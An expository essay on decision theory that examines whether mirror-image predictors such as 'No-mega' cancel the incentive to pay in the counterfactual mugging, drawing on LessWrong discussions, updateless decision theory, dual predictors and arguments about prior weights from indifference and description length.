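# Whether mirror-image counterfactual worlds cancel the incentives in acausal trade

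## Acausal trade and the kinds of mirror world

Acausal trade is cooperation between parties that cannot affect or contact each other. Each party acts on a prediction of what the other does, and both may gain. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The literature on acausal trade is mostly forum posts and their comments, with some papers.

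In an acausal trade, an agent gives something up because a party it will never meet rewards agents who do so. One objection is that it is just as easy to imagine a party that rewards agents who refuse. If the two carry equal weight, the agent seems to have no reason to please either. The strength of this objection depends on which opposite case one imagines, and people have imagined several.

Armstrong (2019) illustrates acausal trade with a prisoner's dilemma played against a copy of oneself, who may be in the next room or in another universe. Suppose an agent and its copy sit in sealed rooms, and each can press a button that costs it $1 and gives the other $3. If both press, each ends up $2 richer, and if neither presses, nothing happens. Whatever the other does, pressing costs an agent $1 and brings it nothing in return. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which judges an act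 by what it causes, therefore doesn't press, and neither does its copy.

But copies reason alike, so both press or neither does. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) traces the disagreement to what one holds fixed when asking "what if I acted differently?" Causal decision theory varies the agent's act and holds the opponent's act fixed. The alternative is to vary the output of the decision algorithm, so that everyone who runs it acts differently too. Under that alternative, each agent chooses between $2 and nothing, so it presses.

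The agents need not be copies, as long as each can predict the other well and presses only if it expects the other to press. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes acausal trade as a process in which agents simulate one another to reach an agreement. It also describes a closely related idea, evidential cooperation, in which an agent takes its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents elsewhere cooperate too. An agent also doesn't have to be certain that its partner exists. If it assigns probability p to such a partner being in the other room, pressing is worth 3p − 1 dollars, so it should press when p is above one third. In Treutlein's model, too, the gains from trade depend on an agent's beliefs about which other agents exist, and an agent convinced that everyone elsewhere is of its own type has nobody to trade with.

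### The counterfactual mugging

The objection about opposite rewards arose in discussion of a puzzle from Nesov's (2009) LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging*. A predictor called Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would pay after tails. Omega can work out what you would do in a situation that never arises. You know that Omega is completely honest. Paying changes nothing else, and you will never meet Omega again.

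Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all branches of the many-worlds picture of quantum mechanics. For practical purposes, the world where the coin landed heads is therefore only a possibility, so you cannot justify paying by the benefit to counterparts in other branches who really collect the money.

Seen from before the toss, the two outcomes are equally likely. Someone who would refuse gains nothing either way. For someone who would pay, the expected gain is

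0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

After the coin has landed tails, the same payment looks like the loss of $100 for no return. A person who knew of the game in advance could commit to paying by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if they didn't. Nesov's puzzle rules this out because you hear of the game only after the coin has landed. If you pay, you do it to satisfy the Omega of the heads world, who acts on a prediction of you and whom you cannot reach. In that respect the mugging is a form of acausal trade with unusually explicit terms.

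Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, wrote the problem as a short computer program, with the sides of the coin exchanged. In one branch the program runs the agent's decision procedure and deducts $100 if the agent pays. In the other it runs Omega's prediction of that procedure and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pays". Dai's agent starts with $100, so if Omega is never wrong, a payer finishes with $5,050 on average and a refuser with $100, which is the same difference of $4,950. Omega does not have to be perfect, because Dai requires only that paying make the favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. With Nesov's amounts, an increase of just over one percentage point is enough, since each point adds $50 to the expected winnings and the expected cost of paying is $50.

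Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a card game that they regard as equivalent to the puzzle, but without a benefactor. Alice draws a card that is either high or low. She may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob reasons well about Alice, and the rules make it best for him to state his true belief.

If Alice draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always shows her low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a full dollar whenever she draws a high one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob can only put the chance of a high card at one half, and she loses 25 cents whatever she draws. Judged from before the deal, then, she does best to hide even a low card, although this loses her 25 cents she could have saved. She accepts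 that loss to reduce what she would have lost if she had drawn a high card.

### Policies, weights and updating

What Alice compares before the deal are two policies. A policy is a rule that says what to do in every situation the agent might face, including those that never occur. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for choosing one. For each policy f, the agent computes

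EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the ways E in which events might unfold, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E on the supposition that it follows f, and U(E) is how good E would be. The agent does this before any input arrives and picks the policy with the highest total. When an input does arrive, it looks up what the chosen policy prescribes for that input and does it.

The weights in such a sum start from a prior, which gives each world a share of importance or probability before any observation. A measure is the rule that assigns weights to worlds, or to parts of a multiverse. In the mugging, Nesov stipulates prior weights of one half for heads and one half for tails, but outside a puzzle the agent isn't given them. The forum writer cousin_it says in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) that the updateless theory can use whatever prior one chooses. Commenters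 on the post disagree about whether the weights are probabilities or measures of how much the agent cares about each world, but they enter the sum in the same way in either case.

Agents that agree on all the weights can still disagree about whether to pay in the mugging. An updateful agent first conditions on what it has observed and then picks the best act. Having seen tails, it gives the heads world a weight of zero, compares −$100 with $0, and refuses. An updateless agent picks the policy that is best by its prior, so it still counts worlds that its observations have ruled out. It gives the heads world a weight of one half, calculates an expected gain of $4,950 from paying, and pays. Before the toss, the updateful agent would have agreed with the updateless one. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points this out for causal decision theory and for its main rival, evidential decision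 theory, which rates an act by what the act is evidence for. Followers of either would see the value of agreeing to Omega's terms beforehand, but would refuse to pay when Omega came to collect.

Choosing a policy instead of a single act does not by itself change the updateful agent's answer. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), an agent that wants to act as it would have committed itself to act must both choose a policy and stop conditioning on its observation. If the agent compares policies after ruling out the heads world, "pay when asked" scores −$100, so the agent rejects it.

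Updateless agents can handle ordinary tasks, even though they appear to throw evidence away. A commenter under the 2010 post objected that a blackjack player should attend to the cards in hand, not to the cards drawn in other universes. As cousin_it replied, the updateless player does attend to the cards in hand. What you do with this hand doesn't affect how you would play a different one, so the worlds with different hands add the same amount to the value of every option and don't change which is best. In the mugging, the heads world does affect the comparison, because Omega bases its action there on how you would respond to tails. An updateless agent can therefore ignore most of the worlds in its prior, but not a world in which someone is predicting the choice it now faces. This is why the possible existence of other predictors, with other rules, could matter to it even while it is dealing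 with Omega.

### Three kinds of mirror world

A mirror world is a possible world like another except that something in it is reversed. People have described mirror worlds that reverse the parties' positions, the rule for rewards, or the agent's own choice, and these have quite different implications for acausal trade.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Counterfactual trade* (2015, posted as owencb) describes trade with a counterfactual world in which two people's positions are swapped. In his example, A can help B, but B has nothing to offer in return. In the counterfactual world, they have close counterparts, A′ and B′, and B′ can help A′. A can therefore trade with B′ by helping B in exchange for B′ helping A′. The trade is worthwhile if A cares about A′ and B′ cares about B. Cotton-Barratt notes that an agent trading this way would treat others as it would like them to treat it, and he tentatively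 suggests that the moral rule could have come from such trade. The same idea might explain why people feel weaker obligations towards strangers than towards neighbours, since it is easier to imagine changing places with a neighbour and to trust that the neighbour's counterpart is imagining it too.

A commenter, gjm, asked what it would mean for a white slave owner in the early nineteenth-century United States to swap positions with a slave. The institutions that made one man an owner and the other a slave did not assign those roles arbitrarily, and it is difficult to describe a world much like the real one in which the two have changed places and are still recognisably themselves. Cotton-Barratt accepted that such counterfactuals are underspecified. He answered that when they are hard to construct, people will be less confident of having a trading partner and will want more benefit relative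 to what they give up before they act. He added that the swap need not be exact, since any world in which the enslaved man holds some kind of power over the owner would serve. Another commenter objected that B′ is a figment of A's imagination, and that one cannot trade with a figment. Cotton-Barratt replied that B′ may really exist in a large enough multiverse, and that even if not, acting as though one were trading with B′ could be a workable shortcut to trading with real people who think the same way.

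Those exchanges concern whether a role-swapped world is definite enough, or real enough, to trade with. Nobody in them suggests that such a world cancels A's incentive to help B, and it could not, because it is the source of that incentive. B′ helps A′ because A helps B. Without the swapped world, A would give something up to help B and get nothing in return.

Another kind of mirror world reverses the reward rule. You and your policy stay the same, but the predictor pays people who would refuse Omega. A comment under Nesov's post calls this predictor No-mega. An updateless agent includes No-mega worlds in its sum over possible worlds, where they favour refusal.

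Another kind of mirror world leaves you and the predictor's rule unchanged but adds a counterpart of you who makes the opposite choice, keeping the $100 if you hand it over. The argument is that whatever you decide, someone almost exactly like you decides the reverse, so your decision doesn't change the total rewards and losses across all the worlds.

Only the reversed rule and the opposite choice give reasons to think that the incentives in acausal trade cancel. Both support the claim that for every possible world that gives an agent a reason to act, a mirror world gives it an equally strong reason to refuse. In the mugging, this would remove the $10,000 from Nesov's calculation and leave only the $100, so an agent who accepted the claim would keep the money.

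## Predictors that pay for refusal, and whether they cancel one another

A reader posting as Caspian introduced No-mega in a comment under *Counterfactual Mugging*, calling the scenario a "counterfactual anti-mugging". No-mega, which is as trustworthy as Omega, appears and describes the mugging to you. It has predicted what you would have done if you had never met No-mega and Omega had asked you for $100. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid. It asks no questions and offers no choice, so your reward depends entirely on what you would do in a different situation, which may never arise.

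Caspian then put both predictors into a single game. You have a magic box with a number p on it. When you open the box, No-mega comes out with probability p and treats you as above. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses a fair coin and plays the counterfactual mugging. Before you open the box, you can commit to paying Omega or to refusing.

If you commit to paying, No-mega gives you nothing and Omega's game is worth $4,950, as before, so the box is worth (1 − p) × $4,950. If you commit to refusing, Omega's game is worth nothing and the box is worth p × $10,000. Paying is therefore better when

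(1 − p) × 4,950 > p × 10,000,

which means that p must be below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. If the two predictors are equally likely to come out, you should refuse. Omega has to be about twice as likely as No-mega before paying is the better commitment.

One commenter at first thought that a person's response to Omega could matter only in worlds where Omega exists, which would make No-mega irrelevant. The commenter dropped this view after realising that a predictor can act on what you would do in a scenario that never happens, as Omega does when it decides whether to pay you after heads. In another comment under Nesov's post, a calculation for the box gives the condition that p must be below 9/29, or about 0.31. This differs slightly from 0.33 because the calculation is in thousands of dollars but mistakenly enters the $100 payment as 1 instead of 0.1.

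Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replied to Caspian that he would collect the $10,000 only if No-mega predicted what he would do knowing about No-mega, because without that knowledge he would have no reason to refuse Omega. So a predictor gives you a reason to refuse only if its reward depends on the choice you would make with the knowledge you have now. If you first hear of No-mega today, you can disregard a No-mega that looks only at what you would have done yesterday. The distinction matters less for an updateless agent whose prior includes No-mega.

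A follow-up comment generalized the objection, arguing that a superintelligence that rewards one response could exist just as easily as one that rewards the other, so the best commitment depends on which you expect to meet. The commenter expected to meet neither, could not rule out fallible human versions of either, and declined to commit either way. Someone answered that you commit to paying only in the exact situation Nesov describes, not to handing $100 to anyone who asks for it. But that narrower commitment doesn't protect you against No-mega, which pays people for refusing in exactly that situation.

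### Half the weight on No-mega

The usual view, also given in the LessWrong wiki's entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, is that an updateless agent pays the mugger. The writer of a November 2020 LessWrong post disagrees, but does not dispute updateless decision theory itself. The writer had changed sides on the puzzle many times and still felt that giving away $100 for no real gain doesn't count as winning, so if the theory recommended paying, that seemed to be a mark against it. To avoid that conclusion, the writer argued that the theory recommends refusing.

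According to the post, the standard calculation leaves something out. Before you learn anything about the mugging, you have to consider worlds that contain Omega and worlds that contain No-mega. The writer gave each predictor half the weight, and split Omega's half equally between heads and tails:

| Situation | Prior weight | If you would pay | If you would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
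| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| No-mega | 0.50 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

On these figures the updateless agent should refuse. The writer argued that this holds even after Omega appears, when the agent may be tempted to forget about No-mega and pay. By then the agent has also seen that the coin landed tails. If it ignores the No-mega world because of what it has observed, it should ignore the heads world too, and then paying the $100 would gain it nothing.

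The writer had an intuition that Omega is somehow more real, or more likely to exist, than No-mega, but could not make it precise. Even if the intuition were correct, the writer thought the case for paying would look much shakier than people usually suppose, because it would depend on multiplying several uncertain numbers together.

### When paying is worth the cost

The box and the table are two cases of the same comparison. Let a be the total weight of the worlds in which a predictor rewards people who would pay Omega, and b the total weight of those in which a predictor rewards people who would refuse. Let k be the weight of the worlds in which Omega really asks you for the money. Every reward is R dollars, and paying costs c dollars.

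A policy of paying is worth aR − kc, since it earns the reward in the a worlds and bears the cost in the k worlds. A policy of refusing is worth bR. The agent should therefore pay if

(a − b)R > kc.

In the mugging, Omega's coin is fair, so the heads world in which it rewards payers has the same weight as the tails world in which it asks for money. If Omega is the only predictor that rewards payers, a equals k, and dividing both sides by aR gives

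b/a < 1 − c/R.

With a reward of $10,000 and a cost of $100, the right-hand side is 0.99, the ratio at which paying and refusing are equally good. Paying is better when the refusal-rewarding worlds have less than 99% of the weight of the payment-rewarding ones.

Caspian's box fits this rule, with b equal to p and a equal to (1 − p)/2, because Omega pays out only if the coin lands heads. Setting b/a to 0.99 gives p = 0.99/2.99, or 0.33, as before. In the 2020 table, b is 0.50 and a is 0.25, so the ratio is 2, about twice the break-even value.

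The ratio is 2, even though the writer gave the two predictors equal weight, because Omega pays out only half the time, whereas No-mega pays refusers every time. No-mega would mirror Omega more closely if it also tossed a fair coin and rewarded refusers only after heads. Then b would also be 0.25, and refusing would be worth $2,500 against $2,475 for paying. Letting No-mega pay without a coin toss therefore accounts for $2,500 of the $2,525 gap in the original table.

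The remaining $25 is the $100 cost of paying, multiplied by the 0.25 weight of the world in which the agent has to pay it. The rewards cancel exactly but the cost does not, so the agent refuses. The agent would be indifferent only if the mirror world reversed the cost as well, so it is misleading to state the objection, as people sometimes do, by saying that the incentives sum to zero. To reverse the cost, No-mega would have to take $100 after tails from everyone who would refuse Omega, and each policy would then be worth $2,475.

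The same thing happens in a related puzzle, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Here Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so even an agent that cares only about the actual outcome has reason to be a payer. The 2020 post expresses fair confidence that one should pay in this puzzle, but also a worry that the No-mega argument might apply to it too. The argument does apply. If Omega and a No-mega that pays refusers $10,000 each have half the weight, always paying is worth 0.5 × $9,900 = $4,950 and always refusing is worth $5,000. The $50 difference is again the $100 cost multiplied by the weight of the worlds in which the agent pays it.

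How far b must fall below a depends on the terms of the offer. In a version with a $5 payment and a $100 reward, the break-even ratio is 0.95. If Omega's coin lands heads only one time in ten, the tails world has nine times the weight of the heads world, and with Nesov's amounts the ratio falls to 1 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.91. When predictors offer different rewards, one has to multiply each predictor's weight by its reward. Another commenter on Nesov's puzzle imagined a predictor that gives $1 million to people who have not committed themselves to paying and empties the bank accounts of those who have. Even if it left the bank accounts alone, this predictor would make refusing the better policy with only a hundredth of the weight of Omega's heads world.

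### Predictors that cancel in pairs

A prior broad enough to include No-mega also includes other predictors, and some of them reward paying. One reply to Caspian proposed a MetaOmega, which gives you $10,000 if and only if No-mega would have given you nothing, and so rewards people who would pay Omega. The same commenter added, less seriously, an O-mega that kills your family unless you follow "Alphabetic Decision Theory". The commenter accepted that Omega and No-mega were about equally likely to exist, but felt that introducing No-mega was a kind of cheating, and asked whether anyone could explain why.

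Another commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* comes close to an explanation. The commenter calls the predictor that rewards payers Metanomega, and estimates that a Metanomega is about as likely as a No-mega to be watching you deal with Omega. If so, their incentives cancel each other and leave Omega's in place.

In a June 2010 LessWrong open thread, commenters developed this idea into an argument about every possible predictor. The discussion began when one commenter reported that Nesov had admitted he didn't know what he would do if he met Omega in real life. Anyone who now intends to pay Omega will lose out if No-mega turns up, and anyone who intends to refuse will lose out if Omega does. We don't know which kind of predictor is more common in our universe. The commenter compared the choice to guessing about beads in a jar without any useful information.

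Someone suggested that predictors that reward payers would balance the No-megas. The first commenter objected that there could be any number of mind-reading agents that reward or punish people for choices in imaginary situations, and asked how anyone could be sure that the balance would favour paying once all of them were included.

The commenter's reply covers all these agents by pairing each with a dual. If an agent does X when it predicts that you would pay Omega and Y when it predicts that you would refuse, its dual swaps the two actions. The dual of an agent's dual is the original agent, so all of them fall into pairs, such as No-mega and Metanomega. The commenter claimed that an agent and its dual are about equally likely in the universal prior, which favours hypotheses with short descriptions, and saw no evidence that either was more likely to appear.

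Let A and its dual each have weight w, and let x and y be the values to you of X and Y. If you would pay, A contributes wx to your expected value and its dual wy. If you would refuse, A contributes wy and its dual wx. The total is w(x + y) either way, so the pair gives you no reason to prefer either policy.

If Omega had a dual of equal weight, that pair would cancel too, leaving only the cost of paying. The commenter argued that the weights are not equal. Omega explains the rules of its game and then follows them. Its dual also claims to be Omega and gives the same explanation, because the definition of a dual swaps only how the predictor acts on its prediction. But the dual gives nothing to people who would pay and tosses the coin for people who would refuse, so it is lying about its rules. In the puzzle, you know that the Omega in front of you is honest, so the deceptive one has negligible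 weight. On this argument, you should pay, because every predictor except Omega is canceled by its dual.

The formula gives the same answer. Suppose that Omega has a prior weight of 0.2, and No-mega and Metanomega have 0.4 each. Then a is 0.5, made up of 0.1 for Omega's heads world and 0.4 for Metanomega, while b is 0.4 and k is 0.1. Paying is better by

(0.5 − 0.4) × $10,000 − 0.1 × $100 = $990,

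which is exactly Omega's weight of 0.2 multiplied by the usual $4,950. No-mega has twice Omega's weight in this example, as much as it likes relative to the break-even value in the earlier two-predictor game, and yet the agent pays.

Paying is better as long as Omega is slightly more likely to be telling the truth about its rule than to be reversing it. Let d be the chance that the being who claims to be Omega is really its deceptive dual. Both beings ask for $100 after tails. After heads, the honest one gives $10,000 to payers, while the deceptive one gives it to refusers. Paying is better if (1 − 2d) × 10,000 exceeds 100, which means that d must be below 0.495. With the commenter's $5 payment and $100 reward, the limit is 0.475.

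The balance between No-mega and Metanomega has to be much more exact. If No-mega has the greater weight, the excess multiplied by $10,000 counts against paying, and Omega's weight multiplied by $4,950 counts in favour, so paying is better only if the excess is less than 0.495 times Omega's weight. When the three have similar weights, paying can be better even if No-mega's weight is well above Metanomega's. But if No-mega and Metanomega each have a thousand times the weight of Omega, a difference between them of one part in two thousand is enough to make refusing better. Saying that two agents are "about as likely" as each other doesn't establish a balance that exact. The commenter who proposed the duals was also uneasy about this and could not prove that a slight asymmetry among very improbable agents wouldn't dominate the sum, especially with high stakes.

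### If every predictor is honest

The first commenter in the open thread objected to how the argument uses honesty. If you can tell deceptive agents from honest ones and give the deceptive ones less weight, the pairs no longer balance, because some honest agents, such as Omega, will have deceptive duals and will outweigh those duals.

Suppose No-mega told you its rule and kept to it. If you swap its rewards but keep its words the same, you get a Metanomega that promises to reward refusal but rewards payment. If honest agents count for more than liars, No-mega outweighs this dual for the same reason that Omega outweighs its own, so the argument that Omega's offer isn't cancelled would also apply to No-mega's.

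The defender of the duals replied that the original puzzle stipulates only that Omega is honest, so you have no reason to trust No-mega and similar agents. If you believed they were all honest, you would face a different problem and need a different definition of a dual, one that reverses both an agent's behaviour and what it says about that behaviour. No-mega's dual would then truthfully announce that it rewards people who would pay Omega, and you could no longer favour one over the other on grounds of honesty.

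This repairs the pairing of No-mega and Metanomega, but we can no longer dismiss Omega's dual as a liar. The new dual truthfully tells you that it tosses a coin and, after heads, rewards people who would have refused to give it money after tails. The defender said that this agent has no bearing on whether to pay Omega, because it rewards people for refusing the dual itself, not for refusing Omega. You can adopt a policy of paying Omega and refusing the dual, and so qualify for both rewards.

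The challenger objected that the defender had introduced duals as agents with opposite reactions to whether you would pay the original Omega, but now had Omega's dual reacting to whether you would pay the dual. The defender attributed this difference to Omega's use of "I" and "me". When Omega says what it would have done if it had predicted your response to "me", its dual uses the same words about itself and never mentions Omega. If Omega had referred to itself by name, its honest dual would be rewarding people for refusing Omega, and the defender would have needed a third definition. The challenger complained that duality was becoming more and more complicated, doubted that there was a proof, and suggested continuing by email.

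The challenger was right that none of these definitions works in every case. An agent's dual can cancel it only if both react to the same choice in the same situation, and changing a single pronoun can determine whether they do. But the case for paying Omega requires no general definition, only that the predictors that reward refusing Omega have no more total weight than the predictors, other than Omega, that reward paying it. Honest No-megas and honest Metanomegas could satisfy that condition.

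Whether these predictors cancel one another depends on the prior. Each No-mega has a dual by definition, but a prior might still contain many No-megas and hardly any Metanomegas. How one pairs the agents doesn't matter, since the formula uses only the total weights. If the prior contains only Omega and a coin-tossing No-mega of equal weight, the rewards cancel and the agent refuses. Adding a Metanomega with the same weight and coin toss as the No-mega would make the agent pay.

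### Whether No-mega proves too much

Nesov replied to the 2020 post that its argument "proves too much". If a problem can include No-mega, it can also include predictors with any other rule. One might pay you $50,000 if you do commit to giving Omega $100. Another might pay you for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, and another for cooperating. A suitable predictor can force any conclusion on an agent that cares about worlds it isn't in. Nesov concluded that people can use thought experiments to study updateless agents only if they assume that no such predictors exist.

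Even a small weight on a predictor that rewards refusal can change the best policy. In the game with the two sealed rooms, pressing is worth $2 to you and not pressing is worth nothing. Suppose there is also a predictor that gives $10,000 to people who would not press. If it has weight p and the original game has the rest, not pressing becomes the better policy once 10,000p exceeds 2(1 − p), which happens when p is above about 0.02%. A commenter in the 2010 thread had noticed the same difficulty with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. An invented predictor could reward you for taking both boxes, and the commenter called the technique "too powerful".

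The 2020 post's writer replied that the mugging differs from these problems. In a prisoner's dilemma, it is reasonable to ignore an unknown being that might reward you for defecting, because worrying about it is a gamble on its existence. In the mugging, deciding to pay is itself such a gamble. You have to adopt the policy before you learn that Omega exists, because by the time you learn that, you also know that the coin landed tails. If it is reasonable to ignore unknown beings with arbitrary rules, the writer argued, you should also ignore Omega and not commit to paying.

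But an agent that maximises expected value doesn't treat refusal as the safe default. Nesov's side argued that the agent estimates the value of each policy and picks the best, with no extra credit for doing nothing. If arbitrary predictors make it impossible to estimate the value of paying, they also make it impossible to estimate the value of refusing.

The discussion then returned to the argument that unspecified predictors need not be banned, because their incentives favor different actions and almost certainly cancel. On this view, it is harder to explain why Omega should count at all, rather than cancel out with the other predictors. The proposed solution was to imagine an agent that knows the description of the mugging but not how the coin landed. This agent gives Omega full weight and each side of the coin a probability of one half, and it decides to pay. By the same reasoning, an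 agent that knows a No-mega is at work should commit to refusing.

No agent in the puzzle is ever in that state of knowledge, since the agent learns about the game and the result of the toss together. The proposal therefore needs a reason for the agent to set aside what it knows about the coin but keep what it knows about Omega. Its proponent admitted that there is no reason in principle. An updateless agent tries to set aside everything it has learned, and keeping the knowledge of Omega while forgetting the coin just happens to give a solvable problem. The post's writer objected that if the agent really starts from its prior, and the prior doesn't favour Omega over No-mega, it is hard to see how paying could follow from the theory.

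Another exchange under the post included the argument that leaving No-mega out is ordinary good practice. Every decision theory depends on a prior, and people keep that prior manageable by modelling only the situation at hand. Nobody analysing an experiment with causal decision theory allows for a refrigerator falling onto the apparatus. For an updateless agent, a comparable case would be a funding agency that refuses to pay for an experiment unless its results are politically acceptable, so that the people taking part adjust their behaviour in advance. Such things can happen, but a model of the experiment would normally leave them out.

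This is a good defence of the thought experiment. Nesov can stipulate that b is zero, just as he stipulates that the coin is fair, and the puzzle then shows what updateless reasoning recommends when there are no other predictors. The defence doesn't help an agent that has to work out which predictors exist. One commenter who broadly agreed with the 2020 post said that an updateless agent might do almost anything in a given situation, depending on its prior. The commenter still thought it most useful to study problems without contrary influences, as long as one remembers that such influences may exist, and added that they are more likely to matter when the problem itself is less probable.

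Suppose that No-megas outweigh Metanomegas by one millionth of the whole prior. With a reward of $10,000, the formula shows that this excess lowers the value of paying by one cent. Omega's offer raises it by $4,950 times Omega's weight, which is more than a cent only if that weight exceeds about two in a million. In Nesov's puzzle Omega is certain to exist, so the excess makes no practical difference. An agent that has never met such a predictor might give Omega far less than two millionths of its prior, and the excess would then make it refuse.

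## Prior weights: when the mirror world counts for less

The 2020 post gives Omega and No-mega half the weight each only because its writer knew of no reason to think one predictor more likely than the other. Someone who wants a firmer basis for equal weights could adopt the principle that possibilities get equal weight when there is no known reason to favor one, or try to calculate the weights from how long a description each predictor needs.

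### Equal weights from ignorance

According to the principle of indifference, you should give two possibilities equal probability if you have no more reason to believe one than the other. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates this with an urn that you know contains either only black balls or only white ones. Before you draw a ball, it seems natural to give each hypothesis a probability of one half. The choice between Omega and No-mega looks much the same.

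The probabilities that the principle of indifference assigns depend on how you divide up the possibilities. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, imagines drawing a book from a shelf where every cover has a single colour. If the possibilities are red and not red, the principle gives red a probability of one half. If they are red, blue, yellow and so on through n colours, red gets 1/n. Neither list is obviously the right one, and it isn't even clear whether turquoise should count as a separate colour.

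Predictors raise the same difficulty. The table below applies equal weights to four lists of predictors, using the amounts in Nesov's puzzle. Metanomega rewards people who would pay Omega, and, like No-mega, it pays $10,000 without tossing a coin.

| Equally weighted possibilities | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Omega; No-mega | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| Omega with heads; Omega with tails; No-mega | $3,300 | $3,333 |
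| Omega; No-mega; Metanomega | $4,983 | $3,333 |
| Omega; No-mega that simulates you; No-mega that predicts you in some other way; Metanomega | $3,738 | $5,000 |

Listing Omega's heads and tails separately leaves refusing ahead of paying by only $33. Adding Metanomega to the original pair makes paying better. Splitting No-mega into two varieties then makes refusing better again, although both varieties pay the same and differ only in how they predict you.

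Continuous quantities cause a similar problem. Suppose the number p on Caspian's box, the probability that No-mega comes out, is too smudged to read. If you treat all values of p as equally likely, the average of p is one half and you should commit to refusing. But Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, points out that a uniform distribution over a quantity is not uniform over its square root. If you treat all values of √p as equally likely, the average of p is one third, almost exactly the break-even point. If you treat all values of the cube root of p as equally likely, the average of p is one quarter and you should commit to paying.

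Because of paradoxes like these, many philosophers reject the principle. In *Principles of Indifference*, Eva tries to rescue it by restating it in terms of comparative confidence. One of the two restatements leads to plainly irrational states of belief, and the other requires giving up a standard assumption.

### When symmetric evidence justifies cancelling

Greaves thinks the paradoxes show only that an unrestricted principle is false. If you know nothing about a coin except that someone is about to toss it, a probability of one half for heads still seems right. Greaves notes that medical statistics relies on similar reasoning, but this leaves open which other cases are similar enough to the coin toss for the reasoning to apply.

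Greaves addresses the worry that we can't know which acts have the best consequences, because even trivial acts have enormous and unpredictable effects. Helping an old lady across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But any such story has an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which failing to help her produces the dictator. Greaves argues that you should give the two stories equal credence, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping.

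She contrasts this with a donation for malaria bednets. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not mirror images of each other, and there is no obvious way to weigh them. No plausible version of the principle requires you to be 50% confident in a claim merely because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

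Greaves writes about the causal effects of acts, but her test also applies to predictors. No-mega and Metanomega are exact counterparts, because swapping "would pay Omega" and "would refuse Omega" throughout a story about one turns it into a story about the other. If you know nothing else about them, her restricted principle supports cancelling them against each other. Omega and No-mega don't match in this way. Omega asks for money itself and pays only after heads, while No-mega asks for nothing and bases its payment on a game run by someone else. An agent may still have no idea which is more likely, but that resembles the case of the bednets, which her restricted principle doesn't cover.

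Greaves concludes that once the exact counterparts have cancelled, an act's expected value depends entirely on its foreseeable effects. In Nesov's puzzle, these include Omega's offer, so the updateless agent pays. If an agent has never heard of such an offer and knows only that unspecified beings might reward either response, the only foreseeable effect of paying is losing $100.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note on Greaves's paper, argues that her distinction between the two kinds of case fails. One reason to doubt the distinction is that perfect symmetry is rare in practice. A forum writer gives the example of choosing between two chairs, one of which will be slightly closer, or slightly older and so more likely to have splinters. Such differences might be too small to worry about, but they mean the evidence isn't exactly balanced. The evidence for No-mega and Metanomega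 could be slightly unbalanced too.

You can also decline to represent ignorance with a single probability. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that indifference principles normally confuse risk, where you know the odds, with uncertainty, where you don't. Greaves explores one alternative, representing your opinion with a set of probability functions instead of a single one.

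Suppose that the functions in your set put the ratio of refusal-rewarding to payment-rewarding weight anywhere between 0.5 and 2. The break-even ratio is 0.99, so paying is better on some functions and refusing is better on others. A liberal rule permits both choices because neither is worse on every function, while a restrictive rule permits neither because each is worse on some function. Greaves finds a third rule more promising as an account of why such decisions are uncomfortable, on which it is indeterminate whether you may pay and whether you may refuse.

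This indecision is different from cancelling. If No-mega cut its reward to $9,000, an agent that gave the two kinds of world exactly equal weight would switch from refusing to paying, but an agent with the range of weights above would still be undecided.

### Weights from description length

The universal prior replaces lists of possibilities with computer programs. Choose a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes it produce a description of x. The prior then gives x a weight of

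2^(−K(x)).

As Hutter explains, this weighting combines two old maxims: keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and prefer the simpler ones. Every world the machine can describe has some weight, which halves with each extra bit in the world's shortest description.

The Solomonoff prior still relies on indifference. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) shows that it follows from being indifferent between the codes fed into a universal machine. An agent using it has to choose a machine instead of deciding how to divide up the possibilities.

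A commenter under the 2020 post used this prior to argue that Omega should count for far more than No-mega. Suppose each takes 1,000 bits to describe, which gives each a weight of 2^(−1000). No-mega affects the agent's decision only if it bases its payment on how the agent would treat Omega. Because No-mega could have based the payment on anything, specifying this choice requires describing Omega's world as well as No-mega's. That brings the total to 2,000 bits and the weight to 2^(−2000), so the agent can act as though only Omega existed.

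The post's writer replied that No-mega doesn't need to simulate your meeting with Omega, just as you can often predict a program's output without running it. The commenter answered that "simulating" covered any reasoning about your behaviour. No matter how No-mega makes its prediction, its rule still refers to a game with Omega, so a full description of the rule has to include that game.

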